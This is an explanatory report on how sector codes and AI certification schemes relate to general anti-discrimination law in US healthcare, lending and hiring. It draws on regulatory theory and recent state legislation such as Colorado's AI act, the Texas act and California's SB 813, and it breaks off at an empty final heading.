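# Industry codes and certification schemes for AI, and how they can support the law

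## What sector codes and certificates do beside a general law

Sector codes and certification schemes for artificial intelligence (AI) spell out how organisations in one line of business should build or use AI systems. Trade associations, professional societies and standards committees write most of them, and independent assessors check whether firms follow some of them. They exist because the laws that apply to AI usually impose general duties, which are stated broadly to cover many sectors, such as the duty not to discriminate or to manage risk. A hospital that ranks patients with software, a bank that scores loan applicants and a company that filters job applications may all have the same duty, but each would have to do something different to meet it.

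Most such organisations are deployers, meaning they use a system that another firm, the provider, developed and put on the market. They often carry the legal duty but know less than the provider about how the system works.

### One duty in a hospital, a bank and a personnel office

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which can be anything from a paper flowchart to a machine-learning model. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination in any tool that uses one of those characteristics as an input. The regulator's letter on the rule, HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence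 and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), prescribes no particular steps. A court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but the rest remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

The letter is most helpful about tools whose faults researchers have already documented. One is an equation that estimates kidney function and gives a different result if the clinician selects "Black". It led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. A hospital can deal with this by switching to a newer equation without the race adjustment. A hospital that has just bought a new model for predicting sepsis may have no such research to consult, and the letter does not specify how many patients to test, how large a gap in error rates between groups is acceptable, or how often to repeat the test. The specific duty to look for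 risk also does not cover a tool that leaves race out of its inputs but picks it up indirectly, for instance through a patient's address, although the general prohibition still applies. For further help, the regulator refers hospitals to research from professional and hospital associations, registries run by non-profit AI organisations, and the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

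Lenders face a more basic uncertainty about what the law forbids. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has banned discrimination in credit since the 1970s, and Regulation B sets out the detail. Until July 2026 Regulation B also covered disparate impact, which Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes as lending policies with discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Banks still had to work out how large a gap in approval rates called for an explanation, and which business reasons were good enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, then removed disparate impact from it, effective 21 July, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, warns in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate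 Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not agree with the CFPB's interpretation. Two organisations sued over the change on 29 October; Rouzer's account is a press release from a group that represents them. Anyone drafting a code for credit models now has to settle whether unintended effects count at all before choosing how to measure them.

Employers have had more detailed help. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in employment, including neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, an article by the law firm Constangy, explains that for nearly fifty years the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have given employers methods for validating a hiring test, monitoring its outcomes and documenting compliance. The federal government is now withdrawing this help. The Equal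 Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, no longer has its guidance on algorithmic hiring tools on its website, the National Law Review reports. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department's stated reason was that they pressured employers into racial discrimination. By October the White House was reviewing a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These moves do not bind the federal courts or remove the statutory basis for disparate-impact claims, as SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, points out. Employers may therefore soon face the same liability without federal guidelines on how to avoid it.

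### From statute to certificate

Several documents and bodies connect a statute to a certificate on a firm's website. The complete chain is set out below, though few sectors have every link.

| Link | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | States the duty |
| Regulation and guidance | Regulator | Adds binding detail, or explains how it reads the duty and what it will examine |
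| Sector code or standard | Industry or professional body; standards body | Turns the duty into practices or measurements |
| Assessment | Certification body or another auditor | Tests a system, or inspects an organisation, against the code or standard |
| Certificate | Certification body | Confirms in writing that the applicant met the criteria |
| Accreditation | Accreditation body | Confirms that the certification body is competent and impartial |

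A sector code is a document, usually from an industry or professional body, on how firms in one sector should meet a duty. A standard is a technical or management specification that a recognised standards body has adopted. A technical standard can specify how to measure a property of a system, such as its error rate for different groups of people. A management standard describes how an organisation should run itself, including who approves new systems, keeps records and handles complaints. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management standard. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* calls it the first international standard for AI management systems. A firm could satisfy it and still have a hiring tool that turns away qualified women, because the assessor looks mainly at the firm's procedures for finding such faults.

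Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, organisation or person meets stated criteria. The scheme owner sets the criteria and rules, but need not have written the underlying standard. For example, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) develops the technical standards for Wi-Fi, while a separate organisation, the Wi-Fi Alliance, runs the certification programme and licenses the logo that buyers see on the box.

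Accreditors examine certification bodies rather than products, so accreditation is no evidence that a particular AI system works well. (In American health care, the word also means approval of a hospital, which causes some confusion.) Only a regulator or a court can decide that a firm has broken the statute. A certification body can report only that the firm met the scheme's criteria at the time of the assessment.

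Lawyers call codes, standards and certification programmes soft law. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. This includes a regulator's non-binding guidance. Soft law can later acquire legal force, most directly when a law or regulation refers to a standard and so makes it part of the rule. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, discuss this as incorporation by reference. Weaker forms of recognition include a safe harbour, which protects a firm from some liability if it follows a named code, and the European Union's presumption of conformity, under which anyone who follows certain European standards is assumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover.

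### Self-regulation, co-regulation and direct regulation

Under self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules and deals with breaches itself. The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies founded, publishes guidance on releasing AI models but has no supervisory authority, as Pasqua notes. Industries often regulate themselves because they face the threat of a law. Video-game publishers, for example, created their rating system to avoid government interference, according to *Soft law 2.0*, an article on incentives in AI governance.

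Under direct regulation, a public authority writes and enforces the rules, as the civil rights office does for hospitals. In co-regulation, industry writes or runs the rules, and a public authority approves them and backs them with its powers. If a firm refuses to comply, a self-regulatory body can expel it or withdraw its right to use the body's logo, but the firm may carry on trading much as before. Under co-regulation, an authority with legal powers can step in.

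### Why private bodies write the detail

The clearest reason to add sector codes to a general law is that people in a sector know how its work is done. Nurses know which software alerts their ward ignores, and recruiters know which fields in an application form applicants leave blank, while a regulator's staff would have to find these things out. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* recommends that in some fields regulation settle higher-level matters, such as the need for transparency, and that experts closer to the technology develop the rest. Microsoft supports the Brookings initiative that published the paper, which is relevant because the paper advises leaving more to companies and their experts.

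Advocates most often cite speed, though the advantage is smaller than it sounds. Marchant uses the term "pacing problem" for the inability of traditional regulation to keep up with AI, and argues that private bodies can adopt and revise a document without formal rulemaking. The Brookings paper concedes, however, that standards can take years to develop. IEEE launched its AI ethics initiative in 2016 and, when Marchant wrote in early 2019, had fourteen standards in preparation, due by the end of 2021. An agency in a hurry can move faster than that, as the CFPB did when it proposed its changes to Regulation B in November 2025 and published the final rule the following April. The argument for private bodies is stronger on revision, since they can update a standard as the technology changes, as IEEE has done with Wi-Fi for decades.

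Private rules can also apply across borders. A provider that sells one hiring tool in Ireland and Ohio can follow a single standard in both, whereas no legislature can write law for both. Marchant adds that soft law can address concerns outside every existing agency's remit. He based his broader case on a forecast that governments would not adopt comprehensive AI regulation for some time. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so a code there can now support a statute as well as fill gaps in the law.

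### Self-interest, weak enforcement and the misread badge

Firms that write their own rules have a reason to choose rules they already meet. This problem is worse for some subjects than for others. Marchant observes in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) that guidelines work better when every company gains from following them, for instance because its products then work with everyone else's, and that AI often needs guidelines that reduce profits. A company whose router ignores the Wi-Fi standard loses customers because the router may fail to connect, but a biased hiring tool still produces shortlists, so its maker may not lose customers.

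Critics and supporters of codes and certificates agree that enforcement is weak. Marchant complains that the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not. Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, report the criticism that token compliance puts careful firms at a disadvantage, since they bear costs that their rivals avoid. Both works propose that outsiders press firms to comply. An insurer can refuse cover to a firm without a risk management programme, and a business partner can insist on a certificate before it signs a contract. Leading scientific journals already require stem cell researchers to show that they followed agreed standards. Such pressure works only if the outsider has something the firm needs, and it gives no remedy to a job applicant whom the software rejected.

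A buyer or a patient may mistake a certificate for proof that a firm obeys the law, when it shows only that the firm met the scheme's criteria. A hospital with a certificate for sound AI governance could still be using the race-adjusted kidney equation. Certificates are easier to misread because there are so many schemes. Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and describe firms that cannot tell which standards to follow or which auditors to hire.

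Arizona State University's Center for Law, Science and Innovation made an early attempt to survey the field. Its database holds 634 AI soft law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from the last three years, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Governments started about a third of them, which surprised the researchers and shows that soft law is not the same as self-regulation. Most of the programmes were strategies, recommendations or statements of principle. Only 99, fewer than one in six, were standards, professional codes, or certification and other voluntary programmes, according to *Soft law 2.0*. About 30% of all the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, but the database doesn't show which mechanisms were used. It also covers only the field's early years, before the AI Act and the general use of chatbots.

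### Supporting a law and replacing it

A scheme supports a law when the legal duty stays enforceable against members and non-members alike. If one hospital joins a certification scheme for its AI tools and another ignores it, both still answer to the civil rights office under the same rule. The member may find it easier to show reasonable efforts because it has records and test results to hand over, but the office can still investigate and find those efforts inadequate.

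A scheme replaces a law when following the scheme becomes the only thing anyone checks. This can happen while the statute stays unchanged. A regulator short of staff, for example, may begin to accept certificates without verifying what they certify. It can also happen when public enforcement stops for unrelated reasons, and lending may be heading that way. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported that the CFPB will no longer use disparate impact under the credit statute. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission has also ended its enforcement of such claims. If a bank's investors still ask for a yearly audit of its credit model for unequal effects, the auditor is now doing work that neither agency will do. But neither agency will act on a bad result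 or pursue a competitor that never commissioned an audit. The lawsuit against the CFPB could reverse this.

Hiring is different, at least for now, because courts can still hear disparate-impact claims under Title VII whatever the EEOC does with its guidelines. They can hear these claims against any employer the statute covers, whether or not it has signed up to a code. A professional code on validating hiring tools would therefore still support a law, and employers would have more use for it than they did when the federal guidelines were secure.

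## When an industry scheme can support a law

Before anyone drafts a code for hiring tools or hospital software, someone has to decide whether a sector scheme is the right instrument. A regulator might do better with a direct rule, and an industry might ignore its own rules if nobody checks. Scholars of regulation studied these choices long before AI was widely used, mostly in mines, meat plants, chemical works and nuclear power stations. Some of their findings apply to AI, though some fit better than others.

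### Company rules with legal force

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", a strict form of co-regulation that works one company at a time. The government requires each company to write rules for its own operations. Public interest groups comment on the draft, and the regulator either approves it or sends it back as too weak. The company then employs its own inspectors, while government inspectors mainly check that this internal team is independent and tough enough. If managers overrule the head of compliance, he or she must tell the regulator or commit a crime. Breaking an approved rule is also an offence.

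The proposal addresses the vagueness of general legal duties, including those on AI. One of Ayres and Braithwaite's examples was the legal requirement that company accounts be "true and fair". The phrase was so vague that a company on trial could easily find an eminent accountant to defend its methods. A single detailed rulebook would have been no better, because it could not suit both a backyard business and a multinational bank. A rule written for one company can be precise and still suit that company. Hospitals' duty to make reasonable efforts against discrimination is similarly vague, and a hospital's own approved plan could specify which models it tests, how often, and for which groups of patients.

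No industry had the full arrangement when Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, but American coal mining came close. Mine operators wrote their own plans for supporting the mine roof, and a federal agency approved them. The agency needed only a couple of working days for most plans and up to thirty for an innovative one. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan.

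A sector code could serve as a template in such a system. Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to borrow rules from one another or from a trade association's model, which would save the regulator work. Small firms could follow default rules instead of writing their own. They thought some limits, such as the amount of dust allowed in a mine's air, should stay national and closed to negotiation. The ban on lenders choosing borrowers by race would be another such limit.

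The approved rules are backed by a series of penalties, which Ayres and Braithwaite drew as a pyramid. Most enforcement happens at the wide base, where inspectors try persuasion. A firm that resists faces a warning letter, then a fine, then criminal prosecution. The regulator can then suspend its licence and finally revoke it. The middle steps are essential because a regulator that can only close a business can hardly ever use that power, and firms know this.

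A similar pyramid applies to a whole industry. The government first lets the industry regulate itself, moves to enforced self-regulation if firms abuse that freedom, and then to direct regulation if that fails. A voluntary AI code is at the bottom of this pyramid, so its members' behaviour depends partly on whether they believe the government would take the next step.

Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that companies would try to write rules that evade the spirit of the law, and that regulators would miss some of these attempts. They suspected that simple company rules would be no easier to evade than complicated general ones, but said that only evidence could settle this.

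### Regulating the plan

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) see a strong case for this approach where results are hard to measure and firms differ. The regulator requires each firm to identify its hazards and plan how to control them, and checks the planning. If the regulator can measure results cheaply, it can instead set a required result, such as a maximum level of pollution. If firms are alike and their technology changes slowly, it can prescribe a technology or method.

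Different AI tools call for different rules under these criteria. The race-adjusted kidney equation is the same in every hospital that uses it, so a regulator could ban it. A sepsis model may perform differently with each hospital's patients and staff, so a planning duty suits it better. A rule about results is possible for a hiring tool, because employers can count how many men and women it selects if they know each applicant's sex. A sector code would add the most in the sepsis case, because it could describe what a competent plan contains.

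Coglianese and Lazer's best-documented example is food safety. Since the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to list the points in production where they can control contamination, set a limit for each, and record what they do when they exceed it. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet after the rules took effect, the prevalence of Salmonella in meat fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product.

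Neither result is conclusive. The reviews covered fewer than 1% of plants, and the Salmonella figures compare the same industry before and after, with no control group. Such comparisons can mislead. In Massachusetts, toxic emissions fell by 87% under a law that made firms plan reductions, but many New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average.

The meat programme also exposed a shortage of skills. Government inspectors were at every plant and could see whether staff followed its plan, but they could not judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need another five years to review all the plans. A health regulator would have the same trouble with hospitals' plans for testing AI models unless it hired people who understood them.

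A law can require firms only to plan, or also to carry out their plans. Planning alone may be enough when the firm gains from the result. A hospital, for example, has medical reasons to fix a sepsis model that misses patients. But an employer may gain nothing by fixing a tool that rejects qualified women, so a law that requires planning for hiring tools would also need an enforceable duty to act on the findings. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash consider that even well-designed strategies of this kind are likely to have results too small and unreliable to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

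### Chemical firms and nuclear operators

American meat plants had government inspectors on site. The chemical industry tried to do without outside inspection in Responsible Care, a programme the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in 1989. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

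The association's members, about 180 firms, all had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could comply by using less office paper. Firms assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify the results. When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

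King and Lenox compared chemical firms inside and outside the programme to see which firms joined and how the programme influenced them. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, although some scholars had argued that peer pressure, new norms and shared know-how could make members comply. Without sanctions, poor performers can join to hide among better firms, and any member can adopt the codes on paper and skip the expensive work. Membership then makes it harder for outsiders to tell careful firms from careless ones.

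Lenox explained in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Comparing members only with their own past could easily have made the programme look responsible for this trend. In response to the study, the industry said it had since replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox's findings therefore apply to the programme's first decade. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

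The nuclear industry took a stricter approach after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates members' plants, using staff on loan from other operators. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, INPO's criteria are broader than those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and aim above the legal minimum. In a presentation that calls INPO an effective model of self-regulation, James Ellis attributes its success partly to chief executives' involvement, numerical grades, confidentiality and the effect on insurance rates. INPO has also been able to turn to a regulator. By the time of King and Lenox's study, it had twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

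Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on well over 100 interviews and concluded that INPO was a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of members with non-members, because the accident and the regulator's response to it could also have improved safety. The regulator, the NRC, was not always strict. POGO, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that since 1984 the NRC had dismissed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring any improvement. But the NRC could still close a plant, and operators knew that INPO might pass on its findings. INPO and the NRC still work together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

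The nuclear and chemical industries both had bad reputations, so reputation cannot explain why INPO did better. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations have regulated their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public or the government distrusts. Distrust may be enough to get a code started, but members seem to need other reasons to follow it. INPO inspected nuclear plants and gave them grades that affected their insurance, and a regulator could act on the worst cases. Chemical firms assessed themselves, and their association offered help to those that made slow progress.

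Most AI deployers are more like the chemical firms. There are thousands of hospitals, lenders and employers, and an applicant rejected by a hiring tool usually cannot tell whether it was biased. One employer's faulty tool is also unlikely to turn the public against all employers. Peer inspection may suit providers better, because there are fewer of them and a scandal at one could drive customers away from the others. Confidentiality like INPO's may encourage operators to be frank with one another, but it would be a drawback even for providers, because people harmed by a biased tool need evidence to bring a claim.

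### Whether soft law is enough on its own

Supporters of soft law base their case mainly on what legislatures can realistically do. In a 2022 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes government control of the internet, Adam Thierer noted that Congress had failed for a dozen years to pass a general privacy law and had also failed to pass a bipartisan bill on driverless cars. He advised even advocates of strict regulation to have a backup plan. Marchant calls soft law a second-best solution that is often "the only game in town, at least initially". Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and other Arizona State researchers, whom Thierer quotes, add that a public commitment creates expectations about how a firm will behave.

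This argument is strongest where no law exists. Hospitals, lenders and employers already have legal duties and need only detail on how to meet them. A code can supply that, but certification may take longer to develop. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation interviewed experts from fields including aerospace, medical devices and cybersecurity for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). It found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, because assessors first need agreed standards and methods.

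Thierer also argues that existing law supports soft law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair and deceptive practices, safety agencies can recall products, and courts can compensate people for harm. But that support depends on an agency's willingness to act, and the Commission has since stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in lending. It could still pursue a bank that advertised fairness tests and never ran them, but a bank that made no such promise would be less likely to face action. People also need to know they were wronged before they can go to court, which is often difficult when software makes the decision.

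In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) argues that the protection of human rights "cannot be left to self-regulation or soft law", mainly because soft law is not binding. The study also criticises the principles then in circulation as too abstract, and quotes a warning about "ethics washing", in which companies promote ethics to avoid regulation.

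A good code can overcome the objection that codes are too abstract. For example, it could name the tests a hiring tool must pass and the records an employer must keep. But a more detailed code still doesn't bind firms that refuse to join, and an employer with a badly biased tool has the least reason to join. If the code is the only protection, applicants to that employer have none. Insurers and business partners can't put pressure on an employer that depends on neither. Where people's rights are at stake, this lack of protection is a decisive argument against relying on soft law alone.

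The objection to voluntary codes does not apply to a code that explains a binding duty. Zuiderveen Borgesius recommends considering rules for each sector, because risks and values differ between sectors, and accepts that voluntary principles could reduce discrimination and give lawmakers ideas. Supporters and critics of industry codes can therefore agree on a code backed by law. Enforced self-regulation would also cover firms outside a trade association, because every firm would have to either get a plan approved or follow the default rules.

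The disagreement remains for harms that no law covers. Most discrimination statutes protect listed characteristics such as skin colour. They may not help borrowers whom a lender's model charges more for shopping late at night, if that habit does not correlate with a protected characteristic. A code is worth having as a stopgap because it could forbid the practice now, although borrowers would still have no claim under discrimination law. According to Marchant, a 2018 House of Lords report recommended an AI code for the United Kingdom that could later provide the basis for statutory regulation. Setting a date from the start for deciding whether to legislate would make it harder for an industry to present the stopgap as a permanent solution.

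### Conditions for choosing a scheme

The table below lists six conditions to check before choosing a sector scheme. A clear legal duty and a credible threat of government action matter most, because a scheme that lacks either is likely to replace public regulation. Both have been problems in US lending since the 2026 changes to fair-lending rules and enforcement. A scheme's designers can partly make up for the lack of the other four.

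Industry has the least reason to give the people affected a voice. Ayres and Braithwaite report that protests by local coal miners led the federal agency to withdraw its approval of some roof plans. The chemical industry had a Public Advisory Panel, but abolished it in 2000 and ended its successor in 2006. A former member of the panel judged in Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* that self-regulation could benefit the public but could only partly achieve what government regulation does. The public needs a place in the scheme that the industry cannot take away, including some check on the industry's influence over the drafting committee.

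| Condition | Sign that it holds | What to do if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear legal duty | A statute binds every firm in the sector, and regulators and courts agree on what it forbids | Ask the legislature or regulator to settle the duty, and treat any code as a stopgap until then |
| Shared reputational risk | One firm's failure costs its competitors customers or brings regulation on all of them | Expect little peer pressure, and look to buyers, insurers or the regulator instead |
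| Observable conduct | Outsiders can test the tool, inspect records or count results | Make firms keep records and open them to inspection before anyone issues a certificate |
| Few outsiders | Nearly every firm joins, or the regulator can enforce the same duty against those that do not | Apply strict default rules to firms without an approved plan |
| Credible public threat | The regulator has several penalties of rising severity and has used them | Strengthen the regulator first, or choose direct regulation by a body that can enforce it |
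| Voice for those affected | Patients, borrowers or job applicants comment on drafts and can see results | Guarantee them a role in the law or in the terms of the regulator's approval |

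## How much legal weight to give a code or certificate

Once a sector has a code worth following, legislators have to decide what legal benefit a firm gets from following it. They can give a certificate no effect in court, let it defeat a claim outright, or choose something in between.

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor, and the employer's screening tool ranks her too low for an interview. A year earlier, a certification body tested the tool and found that it passed men and women at similar rates, but the provider has since updated the model. She sues the employer, arguing that the tool screens out women.

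If no special rule on certificates applies, federal law divides the burden of proof between a woman claiming discrimination and the employer. Under Title VII, she must identify the practice that harmed her and show that it excludes women disproportionately, but she doesn't have to prove that the employer was careless. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, she can win by showing that it refused an alternative that would have served the employer's purpose with less discriminatory effect.

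### Six possible effects

| Legal effect | What the employer must prove | What the applicant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| None | The same as without a certificate | The same as without a certificate |
| Admissible evidence | The same, but it can use the certificate as support | The same, and she can attack the certificate |
| Mitigation of penalties | After losing, that it held the certificate and acted on the results | Her whole case |
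| Affirmative defence | Every condition that the law attaches to the defence | Her case, but she still loses if the employer meets the conditions |
| Rebuttable presumption | That the certificate covered the tool | That the presumed fact is wrong, or at least that there is evidence against it |
| Full safe harbour | That the certificate was valid | Nothing she proves about bias can change the result |

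A certificate has some legal effect unless a law tells courts to disregard it, because a judge can usually admit it as ordinary evidence. Consumer Attorneys of California opposed liability protection in SB 813, a California bill on AI auditing that became law in 2026, arguing that courts can already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. Its letter is quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A legislature might still exclude certificates from court during a scheme's first few years, while nobody knows how good the assessors are. Careful firms would then get no legal benefit from the money they spend on testing.

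Treating a certificate as evidence works well when the certificate may be out of date. The employer can present last year's test, and the applicant can reply that the provider has changed the model since. The judge or jury can decide how much weight the test deserves. But the employer can't tell in advance how much the certificate will help, and the applicant may need to pay an expert to explain why it isn't conclusive.

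A certificate that only reduces penalties does not affect the applicant's case, but if she wins, the employer can ask for a smaller fine because it tested the tool and acted on the results. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, regulators consider a firm's adherence to an approved code when they set a fine. Such a rule rewards employers for their efforts while still holding them liable for bias. A certificate should not reduce compensation, though, because the applicant lost the same wages whether or not the employer held one. The prospect of a smaller fine also offers little to a firm that worries more about lawsuits than fines.

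An affirmative defence lets the employer win even if the tool was biased, but the employer has to prove that it met every condition in the law. This puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the records. If the employer must show that it tested the tool regularly, found the fault and corrected it, the defence encourages work that will help later applicants. If the employer only has to produce a valid certificate, the defence is in effect a safe harbour.

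A rebuttable presumption saves the employer from proving the same fact in every case. A weak presumption disappears once the other side produces contrary evidence, while a strong one stands until the other side proves the opposite. Both are hard to rebut for an applicant who has no data on who passed the screening, since the employer and the provider hold that data.

The presumed fact also has to matter to the claim. A presumption that the employer took reasonable care would help it against a negligence claim, but an employer can lose a disparate-impact case however careful it was. In that case, a presumption that the tool is job-related would help far more, because the employer would otherwise have to prove it.

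A full safe harbour gives firms the most certainty, and so the strongest reason to join, but it is also the most dangerous option when a test is out of date. The applicant might prove that the updated tool passes half as many women as men and still lose the case because the certificate has not expired.

### Following a framework in Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 AI act offered firms an affirmative defence with two demanding conditions. A firm had to discover and correct its own violation, through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be following the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent. A replacement law of 14 May 2026 removed the defence before the act took effect, so no court had to decide how closely a firm must follow a framework to qualify.

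The requirement to correct the violation was important because a firm can follow either document and still have a biased tool. Under the 2024 act, an employer would have had to fix the tool as well as follow the document.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, provides a similar defence in section 552.105 of the state's Business and Commerce Code. The section protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as feedback from others, testing, or an internal review. A firm that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Following the NIST framework is not enough by itself. The defence does not require the firm to correct the violation, but a separate section gives firms 60 days to do so before the state can sue.

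None of this would help the warehouse employer against the applicant. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, and the defence applies only in those enforcement cases, so her Title VII claim would go ahead. The duty that the defence protects firms from is also narrow, because the act covers only intentional discrimination and a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent.

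### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

California's legislature first considered giving certification legal weight near the strong end of the range, but finished near the weak end. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. A defendant could defeat a claim for personal injury or property damage by proving that the AI was certified when the injury happened. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

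The bill called this an affirmative defence, but the Judiciary Committee's analysis described it as "near total immunity". The protection covered deployers and users as well as developers. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts its vehicles on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold the company or the developer liable, and the certifier's only punishment would be losing its designation.

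The rejected applicant would probably have kept her claim even under this version, because her main loss is a job, not a personal injury or property damage. A similar rule for hiring tools would have to cover discrimination claims expressly, which would limit civil rights law.

Consumer groups objected to the immunity, while the California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm", and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. The bill's sponsor, a non-profit called Fathom, thought only a handful of bodies, including itself, could qualify as certifiers.

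In April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. The presumption would have covered only developers, so the company in the self-driving example would have lost its protection. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, explains that a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption was fairly weak, but the committee still warned that it could make trials more complex and lead people to file claims they otherwise would not have. The committee held the bill on 23 May, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service.

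Fathom then planned another attempt. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios (*Bill spotlight*) that the 2026 version would change the type of legal protection, among other things, after input from various groups. The January 2026 version added a state commission and renamed the certifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability protection among the bill's provisions. TechNet, a technology trade association that had also opposed the original bill, complained that the new version "lacks clear incentives".

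The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that the sentence now governing the legal effect of an audit was added in July, as one of several amendments responding to feedback from interested groups. The same analysis quotes the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that nobody could tell whether the commission's safety standards would be advice, benchmarks or preconditions for compliance with other laws. By the final version, legislators had also removed the commission and its planned standards.

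### What California's law does now

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. The law does not require anyone to undergo an audit. A firm is not liable merely because it fails to comply with one of the law's standards, and the state does not endorse any AI system by publishing the criteria for IVOs.

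If the applicant sued in a California court under state discrimination law, the employer could present its audit and she could present evidence of the model's later update. SB 813 would not change who has to prove what. It would mostly confirm what a judge could already do, though it may prevent a dispute over whether the audit is relevant.

The provision makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant, but doesn't mention the audit's result. An employer might therefore try to use an audit that found serious problems as evidence of its own care. The applicant could use the same audit to show that the employer knew about the bias and kept using the tool. The law also defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor could find these controls adequate without measuring how many women the tool passed,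 so a court would need to look at what the auditor did.

The clause may be of little use at first. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for designating IVOs. Its working groups also have to help identify suitable standards. Until the agency identifies some, an employer will struggle to show that its audit followed one.

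A second Californian law, *AB 316* (2025), bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The employer can still present evidence about causation or another party's share of the fault, for instance if the provider changed the tool without telling the employer. A certificate that names the tested version would help the court decide whether the employer or the provider should have noticed the change.

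### Licensed verifiers in other states and in Congress

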